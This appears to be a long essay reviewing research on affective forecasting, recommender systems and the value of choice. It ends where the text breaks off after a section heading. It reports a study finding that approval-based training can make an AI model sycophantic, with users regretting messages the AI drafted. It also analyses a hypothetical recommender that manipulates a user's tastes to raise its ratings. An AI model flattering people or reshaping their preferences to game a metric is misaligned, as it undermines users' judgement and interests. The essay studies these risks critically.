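The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?* reports that Michael Mathieu and Samuel Gosling reanalysed raw data from 16 earlier forecasting studies with 1,074 people. On average, people were wrong about how strongly they would feel, but those who expected to feel worse than others tended to be right. The average correlation between forecast and feeling was modest, at 0.28, according to Levine and colleagues. Because the reanalysis compares people with each other, it does not tell us whether one person can predict which of two experiences they would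 prefer.

In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) report two studies that collected several forecasts from each person. In Study 1, 209 adults in Australia answered questions on their phones for seven days. Every evening they predicted how peaceful, relaxed, excited, enthusiastic, sad, dull, anxious and irritated they would feel the next day. The next day they rated their current feelings up to nine times, and in the evening they rated the day as a whole.

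Participants' forecasts of positive feeling were 2 points out of 100 higher than their evening ratings and 3 points higher than their ratings during the day. They overestimated excitement and enthusiasm but not relaxation or peacefulness. Their forecasts of negative feeling matched the evening ratings but were nearly 6 points higher than the ratings during the day. Predictions for a whole week were less accurate. People expected negative feelings of about 40 points but reported an average of 24 during the week.

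These daily errors are much smaller than the woman's 20 points, but people were less good at telling their better days from their worse ones. When someone forecast a day 10 points above their usual level of positive feeling, it turned out to be only about 2.6 points above it on average. This resembles the second row of the table. Days forecast to be better are still better on average, but the real difference is so small that an argument or a good night's sleep can easily reverse the order.

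The published figures imply a correlation of about 0.3 between a person's forecast for a day and their evening rating of it. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a rough estimate is that the forecasts would put two randomly chosen days in the right order 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. That is low, but the task was hard because people were predicting entire days, including events they could not have known about, and many of those days were probably much alike.

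In Study 2, 69 people, a mix of local college students and Stanford alumni, predicted their feelings about single events. Each morning for two weeks, they named the event they were least looking forward to and predicted how it would make them feel. In the evening, they reported how they had actually felt. On a scale from 1 to 5, they overestimated their negative feelings by 0.16 and underestimated their positive feelings by 0.15. They overestimated boredom and anxiety by about twice as much as negative feeling overall. An event that someone expected to be 1 point more pleasant than usual turned out about 0.6 points more pleasant, so people predicted differences between events better than differences between days. By the same rough calculation as before, they would put two events in the right order about two-thirds of the time. These results call for some caution because people reported their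 feelings after saying whether the event had gone as expected, which may have reminded them of their forecasts.

Neither study tests leisure that people have chosen. Study 1 covered whatever happened during people's days, and Study 2 covered only unpleasant events. Derrick Wirtz and colleagues (2003) came closer when they followed students before, during and after their spring break. The students expected the holiday to be both more pleasant and more unpleasant than it was at the time, and later remembered it that way too. Their wish to take a similar holiday depended on what they remembered, not directly on how they had felt while away. This suggests that experience may not correct people's forecasts as well as one might hope. But Wirtz and colleagues did not send any students on holidays the students had turned down, so we don't know whether they had chosen badly.

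### Errors that could reverse a choice

Some known errors do affect one option more than another. The Happier Lives Institute describes a study of students who were about to be randomly assigned to dormitories for three years. They predicted that the buildings would affect their happiness more than the social life would, although they said social life mattered more when asked directly. They concentrated on the buildings because those differed more obviously than the social life did. Someone comparing two holidays could make the same mistake by studying photographs of the hotels and hardly considering who else is coming.

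A person's current state can have a similar effect. Wilson and Gilbert note that shoppers who have just eaten underestimate how much they will want ice cream later in the week. If a full stomach makes ice cream less appealing but doesn't affect the appeal of a new book, the shopper could easily choose the book even if they would enjoy the ice cream more. In another experiment, people thought that winning a cash prize today would feel better than winning the same prize in the future. A person with this bias may take a small treat now over a larger one next month, even if they would enjoy the larger one more.

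Nicholas Epley and Juliana Schroeder (2014) asked some commuters on trains and buses in Chicago to talk to a stranger, others to sit alone, and others to travel as they normally did. The commuters who talked to a stranger had the most pleasant journeys, but other commuters who were asked to imagine these journeys expected talking to be the least pleasant. This is close to the evidence that the critic in Armstrong's thread needs, because people who followed such a forecast would choose the worse option. It concerns only one kind of activity, though, and people may avoid that activity so consistently that they never discover their mistake.

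Even ranking pleasures correctly is not enough when choosing one means giving up another. Suppose a woman in Ohio thinks that living in California would raise her satisfaction with life by 0.6 points, and correctly expects that leaving her friends would lower it by 0.3. She moves, expecting a net gain of 0.3. If the sunshine makes no difference to her satisfaction, she loses 0.3. She was right that California has better weather and that she would like it, but wrong about how much to give up for it. Even in a world without scarcity, she would have to choose between living in California and living near her friends.

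### Long menus and refused cookies

The case for letting a machine limit people's options also relied on research on choosing. In *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky suggested that people would be happier choosing from two desserts than from fourteen, because they mind losing the other thirteen. In the best-known experiment on this subject, Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (2000) set up a table of jams in a shop. Of the customers who stopped at the table, 30 per cent went on to buy a jam when it held 6 varieties, compared with 3 per cent when it held 24.

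Later researchers often failed to find such an effect. Benjamin Scheibehenne and two colleagues (2010) combined 50 experiments, with about 5,000 participants in total, and found that having more options made almost no difference on average, though some experiments showed harm and others a benefit. Alexander Chernev and two colleagues (2015) then analysed 99 results from about 7,200 participants to find out why the results differed. They found that a large choice causes more trouble when the options are hard to compare, when the decision is difficult (for example, because time is short), and when people do not know what they like. The effect also depends on whether people are trying to make a decision or just looking around.

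Yudkowsky's dessert menu is therefore a poor example for most diners, who know whether they like cheesecake. The danger may be greater for someone in Ishtar's position, who could choose among millions of adventures that nobody has had. Chernev's results also suggest that a machine could take a milder approach than removing options, such as sorting the adventures, explaining how they differ or letting people try short samples.

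The other finding was that resisting temptation uses up willpower. Yudkowsky recalled an experiment in which people who refused a cookie then did worse on a mental task. The experiment resembles one by Roy Baumeister and colleagues (1998), who left hungry students in a room with fresh cookies and radishes. Students allowed only the radishes later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, while those who could eat the cookies kept trying for about 19.

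Large studies using other tasks have found little or no evidence that self-control drains people. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people and found an average effect of 0.04 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on the original theory, led a second project at 36 laboratories with about 3,500 people, which found an effect of 0.06. Defenders of the theory argue that the tasks in the first project were too easy to tire anyone, and a smaller group of laboratories has reported an effect of about 0.1.

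### Counting the wrong choices

The critic's claim is about how often people pick the less enjoyable option, and how much less enjoyable it is. Ordinary records cannot show this, because people seldom find out how much they would have enjoyed what they turned down. In a better study, a few thousand people would each name two things they often consider doing on a free evening, such as playing the guitar and watching a series. They would forecast their enjoyment of both and say which they would choose. On most free evenings over several months, an app would pick one of the two at random for them to do, and ask them at unpredictable moments how much they were enjoying it.

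Each person would have an average score for the activity they preferred and another for the one they would have rejected. Researchers could count how many people had preferred the activity with the lower average, and how many points they would have lost by following that preference. A machine would have little to correct if a tenth of people were wrong and lost 2 points each, but the critic would have a strong case if two-fifths were wrong and lost 10 points each.

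The study would have to be large because enjoyment varies a lot from day to day. If evenings vary as much as whole days did for Moeck's participants, then after ten evenings of each activity, the difference between a person's averages would typically be off by about 5 points by chance. Many people would then appear to have chosen badly when they had only been unlucky. Researchers could estimate how much of the apparent error was chance by analysing everyone's results together. They would also need evenings on which people chose for themselves, because playing the guitar might be less fun when an app has told someone to do it.

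## Whether machines judge enjoyment better than people do

Even if that study found that people often choose badly, letting a machine choose would help only if the machine chose better. It would have to predict what a particular person will enjoy, and then act on that prediction instead of pursuing something easier to measure, such as the time people spend watching. A streaming service might predict correctly which film a subscriber would love and still recommend a series because it will keep them watching longer. A kind aunt who buys her nephew tickets to a musical he can't stand wants him to enjoy himself but predicts wrongly what he will like.

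### Jokes

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019) found in *Making sense of recommendations* that computer recommender systems predicted which jokes people would find funny better than strangers, friends or family did. They chose jokes because friends and relatives should be good at guessing what will make someone laugh. People were still averse to relying on the computers, partly because they thought a human recommender's reasoning was easier to understand. Yeomans and colleagues conclude that a recommender has to be understandable as well as accurate. This matters most if the machine only advises, because people can then ignore its recommendations.

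The experiment compared machines' forecasts with other people's, not with each person's own. My sister may be bad at guessing what I find funny, but that doesn't show that I am bad at it too. The experiment might therefore give Ishtar a reason to trust the Machines' suggestions over those of her friend Sigsimund, but not over her own judgement.

A recommender can do fairly well without understanding humour, because it can rely on other people's ratings. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2015), in *You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn*, tested several simple methods on 100 jokes from Jester, an online joke recommender. They divided 14,000 people who had rated every joke into communities of 250, because a person can usually learn from far fewer people than a large recommender can. They then used each method to predict which of two jokes someone had rated higher. The table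 shows the results when the methods could use ratings of 90 jokes per person, the largest number tested.

| Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Copy one random person's ratings | 54% |
| Use only the length of the joke | 57% |
| Copy the person with the most similar taste | 59% |
| Average everybody's ratings | 62% |
| Average the ten people with the most similar taste | 64% |
| Use the person's own ratings of similar jokes | 65% |

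Even the best method was wrong about a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss. Until someone had rated about 15 jokes, averaging a large crowd's ratings worked better than looking for the people with the most similar taste, because a few ratings are not enough to show who those people are.

A new user with unusual tastes may get recommendations that suit most people but not them. *Recommendation as Generalization* (Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths, 2020) mentions earlier research in which even strangers could do better than recommender systems for such people. Mill worried about them too when he wrote that a custom can suit the majority and still be wrong for someone. Ratings also don't help with an adventure that nobody has had yet.

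### Photographs, and why a second rating is a weak rival

Newer systems can ask people about their tastes. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026), 30 people in their twenties rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. A language model interviewed each person about what they liked and disliked in pictures and in everyday life. The same model used the interview to propose qualities that might explain the person's ratings, and a second model scored each photograph for those qualities. The system combined these scores with the output of an image model trained on the same person's ratings to predict how they had rated 45 photographs not used in training.

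Other participants attempted the same predictions after studying 255 of the person's ratings and a summary of the interview. They did worse than every AI system in the comparison and worse than a method that used everyone else's average rating. Their mistakes tended to be biased towards their own tastes.

The system's predictions were closer to people's original ratings than the ratings the same people gave more than two weeks later. Its average error was about 0.55 points. Most of this accuracy came from the image model, which had an average error of 0.56 without the interview and the proposed qualities. The interview and the proposed qualities helped more with the photographs people liked best, where they reduced the error by 21 per cent on average.

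Abe and colleagues suggest that an AI may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person's future self. But a machine could beat a second rating without knowing people better than they know themselves. Suppose each rating has two parts:

rating = lasting taste + passing variation

The passing variation might come from mood, tiredness or the photograph the person saw just before. Suppose it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a point. A machine with a perfect estimate of the person's lasting taste, and no other information, would miss the original rating by 0.40 points on average. The person's second rating would miss by 0.56, because it lacks the original variation and adds a new one. The machine would be more accurate even if the person knew their own lasting taste perfectly.

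The same problem affects a larger study of jokes. In *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, Rosenbusch and Visser (2023) collected ratings of ten jokes from about 5,500 people in their second experiment. Their model correctly predicted whether someone would call a joke good or bad 76 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for always guessing "good". When 407 people rated the jokes again, mostly four to seven days later, the correlation between their first and second ratings on a finer scale was only 0.49. Rosenbusch and Visser treated this consistency as the theoretical limit for any prediction and reported that their model had exceeded it.

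The limit is probably higher than that. If ratings consist of lasting taste and passing variation, a correlation of 0.49 between two ratings means lasting taste accounts for 49 per cent of the variation in a single rating. The model accounted for 34 per cent, so it had room to improve. It also used people's answers about whether each joke seemed friendly or aggressive and whether they had understood it, which they could give only after reading the joke. A version that used only the person's ratings of other jokes and other people's ratings of the same joke was right 67 per cent of the time. Those ratings are closer to what a machine would have when choosing a joke for someone.

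### Another person's experience against one's own forecast

None of these experiments asked people to forecast their own enjoyment. The nearest comparison is a 2009 speed-dating experiment by Gilbert and others, which Analytis and colleagues describe. Participants saw a picture of their date and read details such as age, height and favourite film, then predicted how much they would enjoy the date. Another randomly chosen participant's experience was a better guide to their enjoyment than their own prediction.

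A machine could therefore sometimes improve on people's own forecasts just by telling them how much the last person enjoyed the same thing. This works only if people tend to agree. People apparently agreed enough about dates for this to work, but one random person's rating of a joke predicted another person's hardly better than a coin toss. A machine's advantage is likely to be largest for experiences that are new to the person, familiar to many others and similarly pleasant for most of them. It would probably be smaller for a violinist deciding whether to practise or read tonight, since she has done both hundreds of times and can learn little from other people's evenings.

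The speed-dating result also supports giving people information, but not necessarily letting a machine decide. Someone who hears that the last three daters had a dull time can weigh this and still choose to go. They may have a good reason that the others lacked, such as a shared love of birdwatching.

### What behaviour leaves out

Good predictions help only if the machine predicts the right thing. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who both worked on the joke study, later wrote *The Inversion Problem* with others (Kleinberg et al., 2023). It discusses machines that predict behaviour when their designers care about a mental state, and compares this with sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, but the commander wants to know how far away an object is. Calculating that distance requires knowing how sound travels through water. Similarly, inferring what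 people value from what they do requires knowing how their minds produce their behaviour. Kleinberg et al. call this an inversion problem because the machine has to work backwards from the behaviour to the mental state.

They imagine a "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. It always reorders the milk, and it finds new foods the owner likes. But the owner cannot resist Doritos and has always managed this by buying only a few small bags. When the Doritos are eaten, the pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. Soon the owner is eating far more Doritos than they want to. Another year of tracking would not correct the mistake, since the pantry would only become better at predicting how many Doritos the owner will eat.

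A similar mistake could arise with television. Suppose a woman has a free hour and a streaming service can offer her one of two shows. She would watch the first for 60 minutes and rate it 4 out of 10, or watch the second for 25 minutes and rate it 8. A service that ranks shows by viewing time would offer her the first, while one that ranks them by ratings would offer her the second.

Multiplying the two numbers leaves out what she does with the time she saves. If the ratings describe how good each minute feels, the longer show gives her 60 × 4 = 240 points of enjoyment and the shorter one 25 × 8 = 200. But the shorter show also leaves her with 35 minutes. To make up the 40-point difference, she only has to spend them on something she would rate above 40 ÷ 35, or about 1.1. Phoning her brother would probably be enough. The service cannot count the phone call because its records stop when she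 turns off the television.

People can also like novelty more than their past behaviour suggests. Kleinberg et al. note that people explore new things less than would be good for them. A system that learns from their choices may infer that they like only what they already know, and keep offering it. This would be a serious fault in a machine meant to provide fun in Yudkowsky's sense, which includes novelty.

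Kleinberg et al. suggest two partial remedies. Designers can compare behaviours that require different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end. If people often click on a kind of article but seldom finish it, their clicks are probably a poor guide to what they value. Designers can also survey a small sample of users and apply the results to similar people. For example, they might learn that 50-year-old pantry owners deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while 18-year-old athletes mind much less. But even the most thoughtful behaviour on record may not be thoughtful enough to show what people value, and Kleinberg et al. say that estimating the remaining error requires mathematical models of psychology that mostly do not exist yet.

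Kleinberg et al. hope to recover what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, a kind of idealised preference. This may differ from experienced enjoyment, because someone could deliberately choose a worthy documentary and be bored by it. In cases like Joe's cake and fruit, there may also be no definite preference to recover. Kleinberg et al. accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences, but they think a pantry designed merely to allow for the possibility that people don't want the Doritos they eat would still be an improvement.

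### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Social media companies have faced the same choice of what to measure. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023, when Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would respond to them, for example by replying, sharing or lingering for two minutes. The researchers collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each user and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the posts and asked users how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

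Overall, users liked the posts from Twitter's ranking slightly more than recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political posts less than recent political posts, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked posts also expressed considerably more anger, and users felt 0.27 standard deviations angrier after reading them. They felt sadder and more anxious too, but also 0.12 standard deviations happier.

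This is weaker evidence against measuring engagement than the pantry example might suggest. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, and users did not judge the posts it chose to be worse on average. The conflict between what held people's attention and what they said they wanted was mainly about politics. The answers also don't show which feed was more enjoyable, because users who felt both angrier and happier may have had a better or a worse time. In experiments that Kleinberg et al. cite, people who disconnected from social media became happier, which is more discouraging for social media as a whole.

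Milli and colleagues also built a feed from the ten posts each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and made people happier than Twitter's ranking did. But it removed posts from political opponents and attacks on the user's own side, while leaving attacks on the other side at about the same level. The researchers had only about twenty posts per user to choose from, so a larger selection might have included more civil posts from opponents. Even so, a feed that users say they want could make them more one-sided.

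Companies may soon have a stronger incentive to measure enjoyment badly. In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) expect entertainment to become a main source of income for large AI companies. They cite a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, in which 73 per cent said they had used AI companions, most often for entertainment. Kommers and Holtzman point out that researchers test AI systems for many cultural harms but have no agreed way to tell whether AI entertainment benefits people. They suggest considering how it affects people's sense of meaning, identity and relationships, but have not turned this into a score that a machine could optimise.

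### When people approve of the wrong help

Asking people for ratings seems a natural alternative to tracking how long they watch. Developers already train language models on people's comparisons of answers, often using a "preference model" that estimates how much people would like a new answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that such training can encourage sycophancy, in which a model flatters or agrees with people at the expense of accuracy.

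Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic when their group used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's model, Claude, without reading them individually. They looked for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. Even the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The risks were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In one pattern, people asked for romantic messages across 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Claude supplied the exact words and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before replying, and they appeared to send the messages almost unchanged.

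Sharma and colleagues then examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation. This could be because people who treat an AI as an authority also give more generous ratings. But they also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and on artificial requests it sometimes preferred the riskier reply to the same request.

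The researchers could not see what users did after a conversation, so they mostly measured the potential for harm rather than how many people were harmed. They also accept that people may have a lasting wish to defer to someone else, and that deferring is not always bad for them. But they did find some direct evidence of harm. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Any rating they gave when they first saw the draft could not have reflected that regret.

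Both sides of the argument in Armstrong's thread can use this study. Someone who distrusts machines can say it shows what happens when a machine pursues a bad criterion, in this case approval. The critic who thought people had too much control can reply that people supplied the approval, and that some gave a thumbs-up to help that could weaken their own judgement, even with the conversation in front of them. Both points are fair. A machine that decides what is fun needs a better criterion than immediate approval, and people who decide for themselves can't assume that their immediate approval shows what is good for them.

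Later ratings would probably be better, because a person who has sent the message and seen the result knows more than when they read the draft. Anderson and colleagues propose later ratings for advice. But waiting does not solve the problem if the machine has changed what the person likes in the meantime.

### Raising the score by changing the person

Suppose a woman likes documentaries, but the streaming service is bad at choosing them for her. She rates the good half of its choices 8 and the dull half 3, so her average rating for documentaries is 5.5. She rates every quiz show 5. If the service's designers train it to maximise this week's ratings, it will keep showing her documentaries.

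Suppose they train it to maximise her ratings over a whole year. It shows her only quiz shows all winter. She gets used to them, learns the presenters' names and starts rating the shows 7. She also loses patience with documentaries.

| | Documentaries, average rating | Quiz shows, average rating | Best average the service can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Spring | 4 | 7 | 7 |

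The service loses half a point per show at first but later gains one and a half. Changing her taste may be easier than learning to satisfy it. If training rewards high ratings over a long period, the system can find this strategy by trial and error without anyone intending it, just as it might find a better way to choose documentaries.

If the company asks her in spring how satisfied she is, she will honestly answer 7, though by her autumn standards the shows she now spends her evenings on are worth 5. A hedonist could say the change did her good, provided she enjoys the quiz shows as much as she says. Someone who thinks a good life includes knowledge might say it harmed her. The survey cannot show who is right, because she might give the same answers if a patient friend had taught her to love opera.

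Her other ratings give a better clue. She gained a taste for quiz shows, but her rating for documentaries fell from 5.5 to 4. A new taste is easier to welcome if it leaves the old ones intact. The company could also have asked her in autumn whether she wanted to become a fan of quiz shows. Her answer would not be decisive, since people often cannot appreciate a pleasure before they acquire it, but the service would not have influenced her answer. Limits on influence like those of Kanwal and Tran could prevent large changes of this kind, including some good ones.

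There is little evidence that existing feeds change people this deeply. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts their feed has shown them, so over time a ranking can affect even a feed that only lists recent posts. This changes what people see without necessarily changing what they like. In experiments they describe, changing the rankings on Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' hostility towards political opponents over periods of up to three months. But a taste for quiz shows may be easier to change than a political loyalty, and a machine that talked to someone every day for years would have far more opportunity to change it.

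### A test of prediction and aim

The study of free evenings proposed earlier could include the missing comparison. Before the app picked one of two activities at random, the person and a machine would separately forecast how much the person would enjoy each. The person would then see the machine's forecast and forecast again. Researchers would compare all three forecasts for the activity picked with the enjoyment the person reported during that activity.

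The most informative cases would be those where the person and the machine ranked the activities differently. Suppose they disagreed for 30 people out of 100, and the machine was right about 18 of them. Following the machine would help those 18 and harm the other 12, a net gain for only six people in 100. If it was right about 27, the net gain would be 24, and people would have a good reason to listen to it. Whether it should also decide for them would depend on how accurately they forecast their own enjoyment after seeing its forecasts. If they were then as accurate as the machine, advice would be enough. The case for letting the machine decide would be stronger if people ignored its forecasts and kept choosing evenings they enjoyed less.

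Testing the machine's aim would take longer. Researchers could randomly assign people to recommenders that maximised viewing time, immediate ratings or ratings a month later, and let others choose without a recommender. For a year they would ask everyone at random moments, including when the television was off, how much they were enjoying themselves, and would not use the answers to train the recommenders. They would also have everyone try the same varied activities at the start and end of the year, to see whether they had stopped enjoying some or begun enjoying others. The critic in Armstrong's thread would have strong support if one of the recommenders clearly made people's days more enjoyable than their own choices did, without reducing the range of things they could enjoy.

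## Whether choosing for oneself is part of the enjoyment

People might enjoy the activities they choose more than better ones picked by a recommender, because choosing may be enjoyable in itself. Suppose a woman would rate an evening at a jazz club 65 out of 100 if she chose it, but only 60 if a machine sent her there. She would rate a pottery class 63 if the machine sent her to it. A machine designed only to maximize her enjoyment would let her choose the jazz club. If choosing added only 1 point, the machine would send her to the pottery class, and anyone who objected would need a reason other than enjoyment, such as the value of directing one's own life.

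The machine could also recommend the pottery class and leave the decision to her. If she took the advice and still felt that she had chosen, she would get 63 points plus the 5 from choosing. A large benefit from choosing is therefore a good reason for the machine to give advice, as long as the advice does not spoil that benefit.

### How much choosing adds

In a 1978 experiment, Miron Zuckerman and colleagues let some people choose three puzzles out of six and assigned three puzzles to others. Later, those who had chosen their puzzles spent more of their free time on the puzzles. Psychologists treat this as a sign of intrinsic motivation, or wanting to do something for its own sake.

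Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008), in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*, combined 41 experiments of this kind from the United States and Canada. Having a choice raised intrinsic motivation by about 0.30 standard deviations. In the 16 samples that reported enjoyment or liking, the effect was 0.36. If enjoyment follows a bell curve, a random person who was given a choice would enjoy the task more than a random person who wasn't about 60 per cent of the time. The true effect may be smaller, because published experiments found an effect twice as large as unpublished ones. When Patall and colleagues corrected for results that seemed to be missing, the overall effect fell from 0.30 to between 0.21 and 0.24.

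Some of this benefit may come from getting a more suitable task. To control for that, many experimenters gave each person in the comparison group the same task that one of the choosers had picked. The effect in these experiments was 0.37, so choosers were not simply picking better puzzles. But a puzzle may suit the chooser better than their partner in the comparison group. For example, someone who loves mazes will choose them, and the partner has to do the same mazes even if they hate them.

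A better fit is less likely to explain the largest effects, which came from choices that hardly affected the task. In one experiment, children learning mathematics from a computer game could choose their icon and the names of the characters. Choices like these raised motivation by 0.59 standard deviations, while choosing between whole activities raised it by only 0.16. This difference was clear in one of the two statistical models that Patall and colleagues used but not in the other. If the difference is real, a machine that maximised enjoyment might let Ishtar name her triplane but decide where it crashes, giving her much of the pleasure of choosing with very little say over her life.

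Pressure seems to reduce the benefit of choosing. Some experimenters needed most choosers to pick a particular task, so they made the alternatives less attractive or hinted at which one to pick. In one case, they told people that listening to a comedy tape would be really helpful but that the choice was entirely theirs. The average effect in these experiments was 0.20. A machine that recommended the pottery class too persuasively could therefore lose some of the 5 points it was meant to keep.

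It also matters who chooses instead. Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper (1999) found that European American children enjoyed a mathematics task most when they chose for themselves. Asian American children enjoyed it most when members of their own group chose for them, less when they chose for themselves, and least when the choice was made by someone who meant little to them. Each comparison involved only about 30 children, but the study suggests that people's enjoyment of a machine's choices could depend on whether they think of the machine as a stranger or as one of their own. Botti, Iyengar and McGill (2022), in *Choice freedom*, add that people may keep a sense of control when a benevolent agent acts for them, provided they freely handed over the choice.

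### Wanting to choose without enjoying it

People sometimes want to choose even when it makes them less satisfied. *The psychological pleasure and pain of choosing* (Botti and Iyengar, 2004) used imagined scenarios and laboratory tasks to compare people who chose for themselves with people who did not. Choosers were more satisfied with the result than non-choosers when they liked the options, but less satisfied when they disliked them. People did not foresee this and preferred to choose anyway.

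Botti and colleagues explain this by responsibility. People feel that a result they chose is their own doing, which makes a good result better and a nasty food or painful treatment worse. This is a fairly good reason to let people choose in a utopia, where most of the options should be pleasant. In an experiment they describe, people liked an option more if they had chosen it themselves, but only when they thought of the choice as for pleasure rather than a practical purpose. Ishtar still faces one unpleasant choice, between losing her violin and losing Ted. She might suffer less if the Machines decided for her, although she did ask for real consequences.

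Even pleasant choices can reduce enjoyment. Botti and colleagues report that people who repeatedly chose what to consume grew tired of it sooner than people who had it chosen for them. In *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002), photography students who could change their minds about which prints to keep liked their prints less than students who could not. Most people nevertheless wanted that option. Anderson and colleagues want users to be able to overrule an AI adviser at any time, and this freedom might also reduce enjoyment. It could still be worth having as protection against a bad adviser.

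Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017), in *The intrinsic value of choice*, measured how much money people would give up to make a decision themselves. They analysed data from 50 people who repeatedly tried to pick the winning shape from a pair. A correct pick won £10 in some rounds and avoided a £10 loss in others. There was no pattern to find, so people were right half the time. After seeing an algorithm's accuracy and fee, they could let it choose instead.

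People would have done best by handing over half the decisions, but they handed over only about 29 per cent. They kept the decision 47 per cent of the time when delegating was the better option, and delegated only 5 per cent of the time when it was the worse one. Guessing was worth £5 on average when £10 was at stake, but an algorithm had to be worth £8.15 after its fee before people were as likely to use it as not. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues call the £3.15 difference the control premium. It rose to £4.18 when people were trying to avoid losses.

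Overconfidence explains some of this, because people thought they were right 57 per cent of the time. Allowing for that reduced the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. People also judged quite accurately how well they had delegated, which Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues take as evidence that participants knew they were losing money. However, pay depended on the average result of ten decisions, so keeping control cost a typical participant only about 70 pence.

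Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not ask whether people enjoyed choosing. Some participants may have distrusted algorithms, as people did with joke recommenders. Others may have wanted to decide without getting much pleasure from it, which would fit Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking. The premium therefore shows that people want control, but we can't use it to measure how much they enjoy choosing.

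### Games that set their own difficulty

Video games come closest to a direct test of who should control a person's fun, because either the player or the program can set the difficulty. In *How to Present Game Difficulty Choices?* (2016), Smeddinck, Mandryk and colleagues had 40 people play three versions of a game in which a bird tries to fly as high as possible in 60 seconds. In one version, players picked the difficulty from a menu. In another, they picked it within the game by choosing how strong a jetpack boost the bird got at the start. In the third, the program adjusted the difficulty based on their recent performance, and players could not choose it themselves.

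The method of setting difficulty affected how much autonomy players felt they had. Most said they preferred to set the difficulty themselves, but automatic adjustment made no notable difference to their overall experience. Smeddinck and colleagues got similar results in a second experiment with a different game. If choosing the difficulty added much enjoyment, the effect should have appeared in these experiments, since players could see whether they had a choice.

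In *User Experience With Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment Methods for an Affective Exergame*, Darzi, McCrea and Novak (2021) had fifty students play a version of the tennis-like game Pong for 18 minutes by tilting one arm. Every two minutes, the students said how they would like the ball speed and paddle size to change. The game followed these wishes for only ten students. For the other four groups of ten, it made random changes or based them on the score, sometimes combined with personality tests and with measurements such as breathing and skin temperature. None of the students knew which method their game used, and some breathed rapidly to see whether it would respond.

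The groups did not differ significantly in enjoyment or in flow, the state of absorption that Csikszentmihalyi studied. But each group had only ten people. If choosing raised enjoyment by 0.36 standard deviations, as in Patall's analysis, a comparison of groups that small would detect the difference only about one time in ten. Each group would need about 120 people to detect it four times in five.

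Darzi and colleagues found that, among the 40 players whose wishes the game ignored, those whose ball speed happened to change as they wanted tended to enjoy the game more, with a correlation of 0.38. These players also tended to feel more pressure. The study found no such link between paddle size and enjoyment.

Other evidence on fit is mixed. According to *Leveling up fun*, which analyses three large sets of game data and two experiments, players prefer intermediate difficulty, but their expectations and sense of success also affect enjoyment. In the experiment reported in *Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment*, an AI secretly adjusted how well it played. Players did not notice, and they enjoyed the game about equally whether the AI made it easy, balanced or hard. If fit matters this little in some games, players would enjoy those games about as much whether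 a machine set the difficulty perfectly or they set it badly themselves.

### Whether an illusion of choice would be enough

These experiments involve having a choice, believing that one has a choice, and getting something that suits one better, which can occur separately. In the puzzle experiments, choosers had all three. In the Pong experiment, ten players had a real choice without knowing it, while some of the others may have wrongly believed they had one.

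Much of the benefit may come from believing that one has a say. In an aerobics experiment that Patall and colleagues included, some people rated 12 pieces of music and were told that the class would hear what participants preferred. Others exercised to the same music without this information. The people who thought they had a say scored almost one standard deviation higher on interest and enjoyment. The experiment had only 34 participants, and a similar one with 60 found an effect less than half as large. No individual could have had much influence over the music for a whole class, although the selection may have suited the people who rated it better than the others.

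People also value choosing when it cannot improve the outcome. Botti and colleagues describe an experiment in which people put a higher price on a lottery ticket if they had picked it themselves, even though their chance of winning was the same.

A capable machine could probably fake a choice convincingly, since even human researchers were seldom caught when they secretly swapped the photographs men had chosen. The Machines could let Ishtar choose between a desert, a jungle and a sunken city after arranging for the mechanical tiger to attack her in any of them. She might enjoy the adventure just as much as if her choice had affected it.

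We cannot tell from enjoyment scores whether fake choices would be good enough. Suppose people give both real and fake choices 70 out of 100. A hedonist would conclude that nothing is missing from the fake ones. Someone who agrees with Nozick that people want to actually choose would say that people given fake choices have lost something without noticing. Both expected equal scores, so the result gives neither a reason to change their mind. If fake choices scored only 65, the hedonist could say that the illusion was not convincing enough.

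Real choices also have a practical advantage. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may value choice partly because they learn from it which actions bring rewards. If Ishtar picks the jungle and meets a tiger that she would also have met in the desert, she may wrongly learn to avoid jungles and choose worse if she ever gets a real choice.

### An experiment to separate the three

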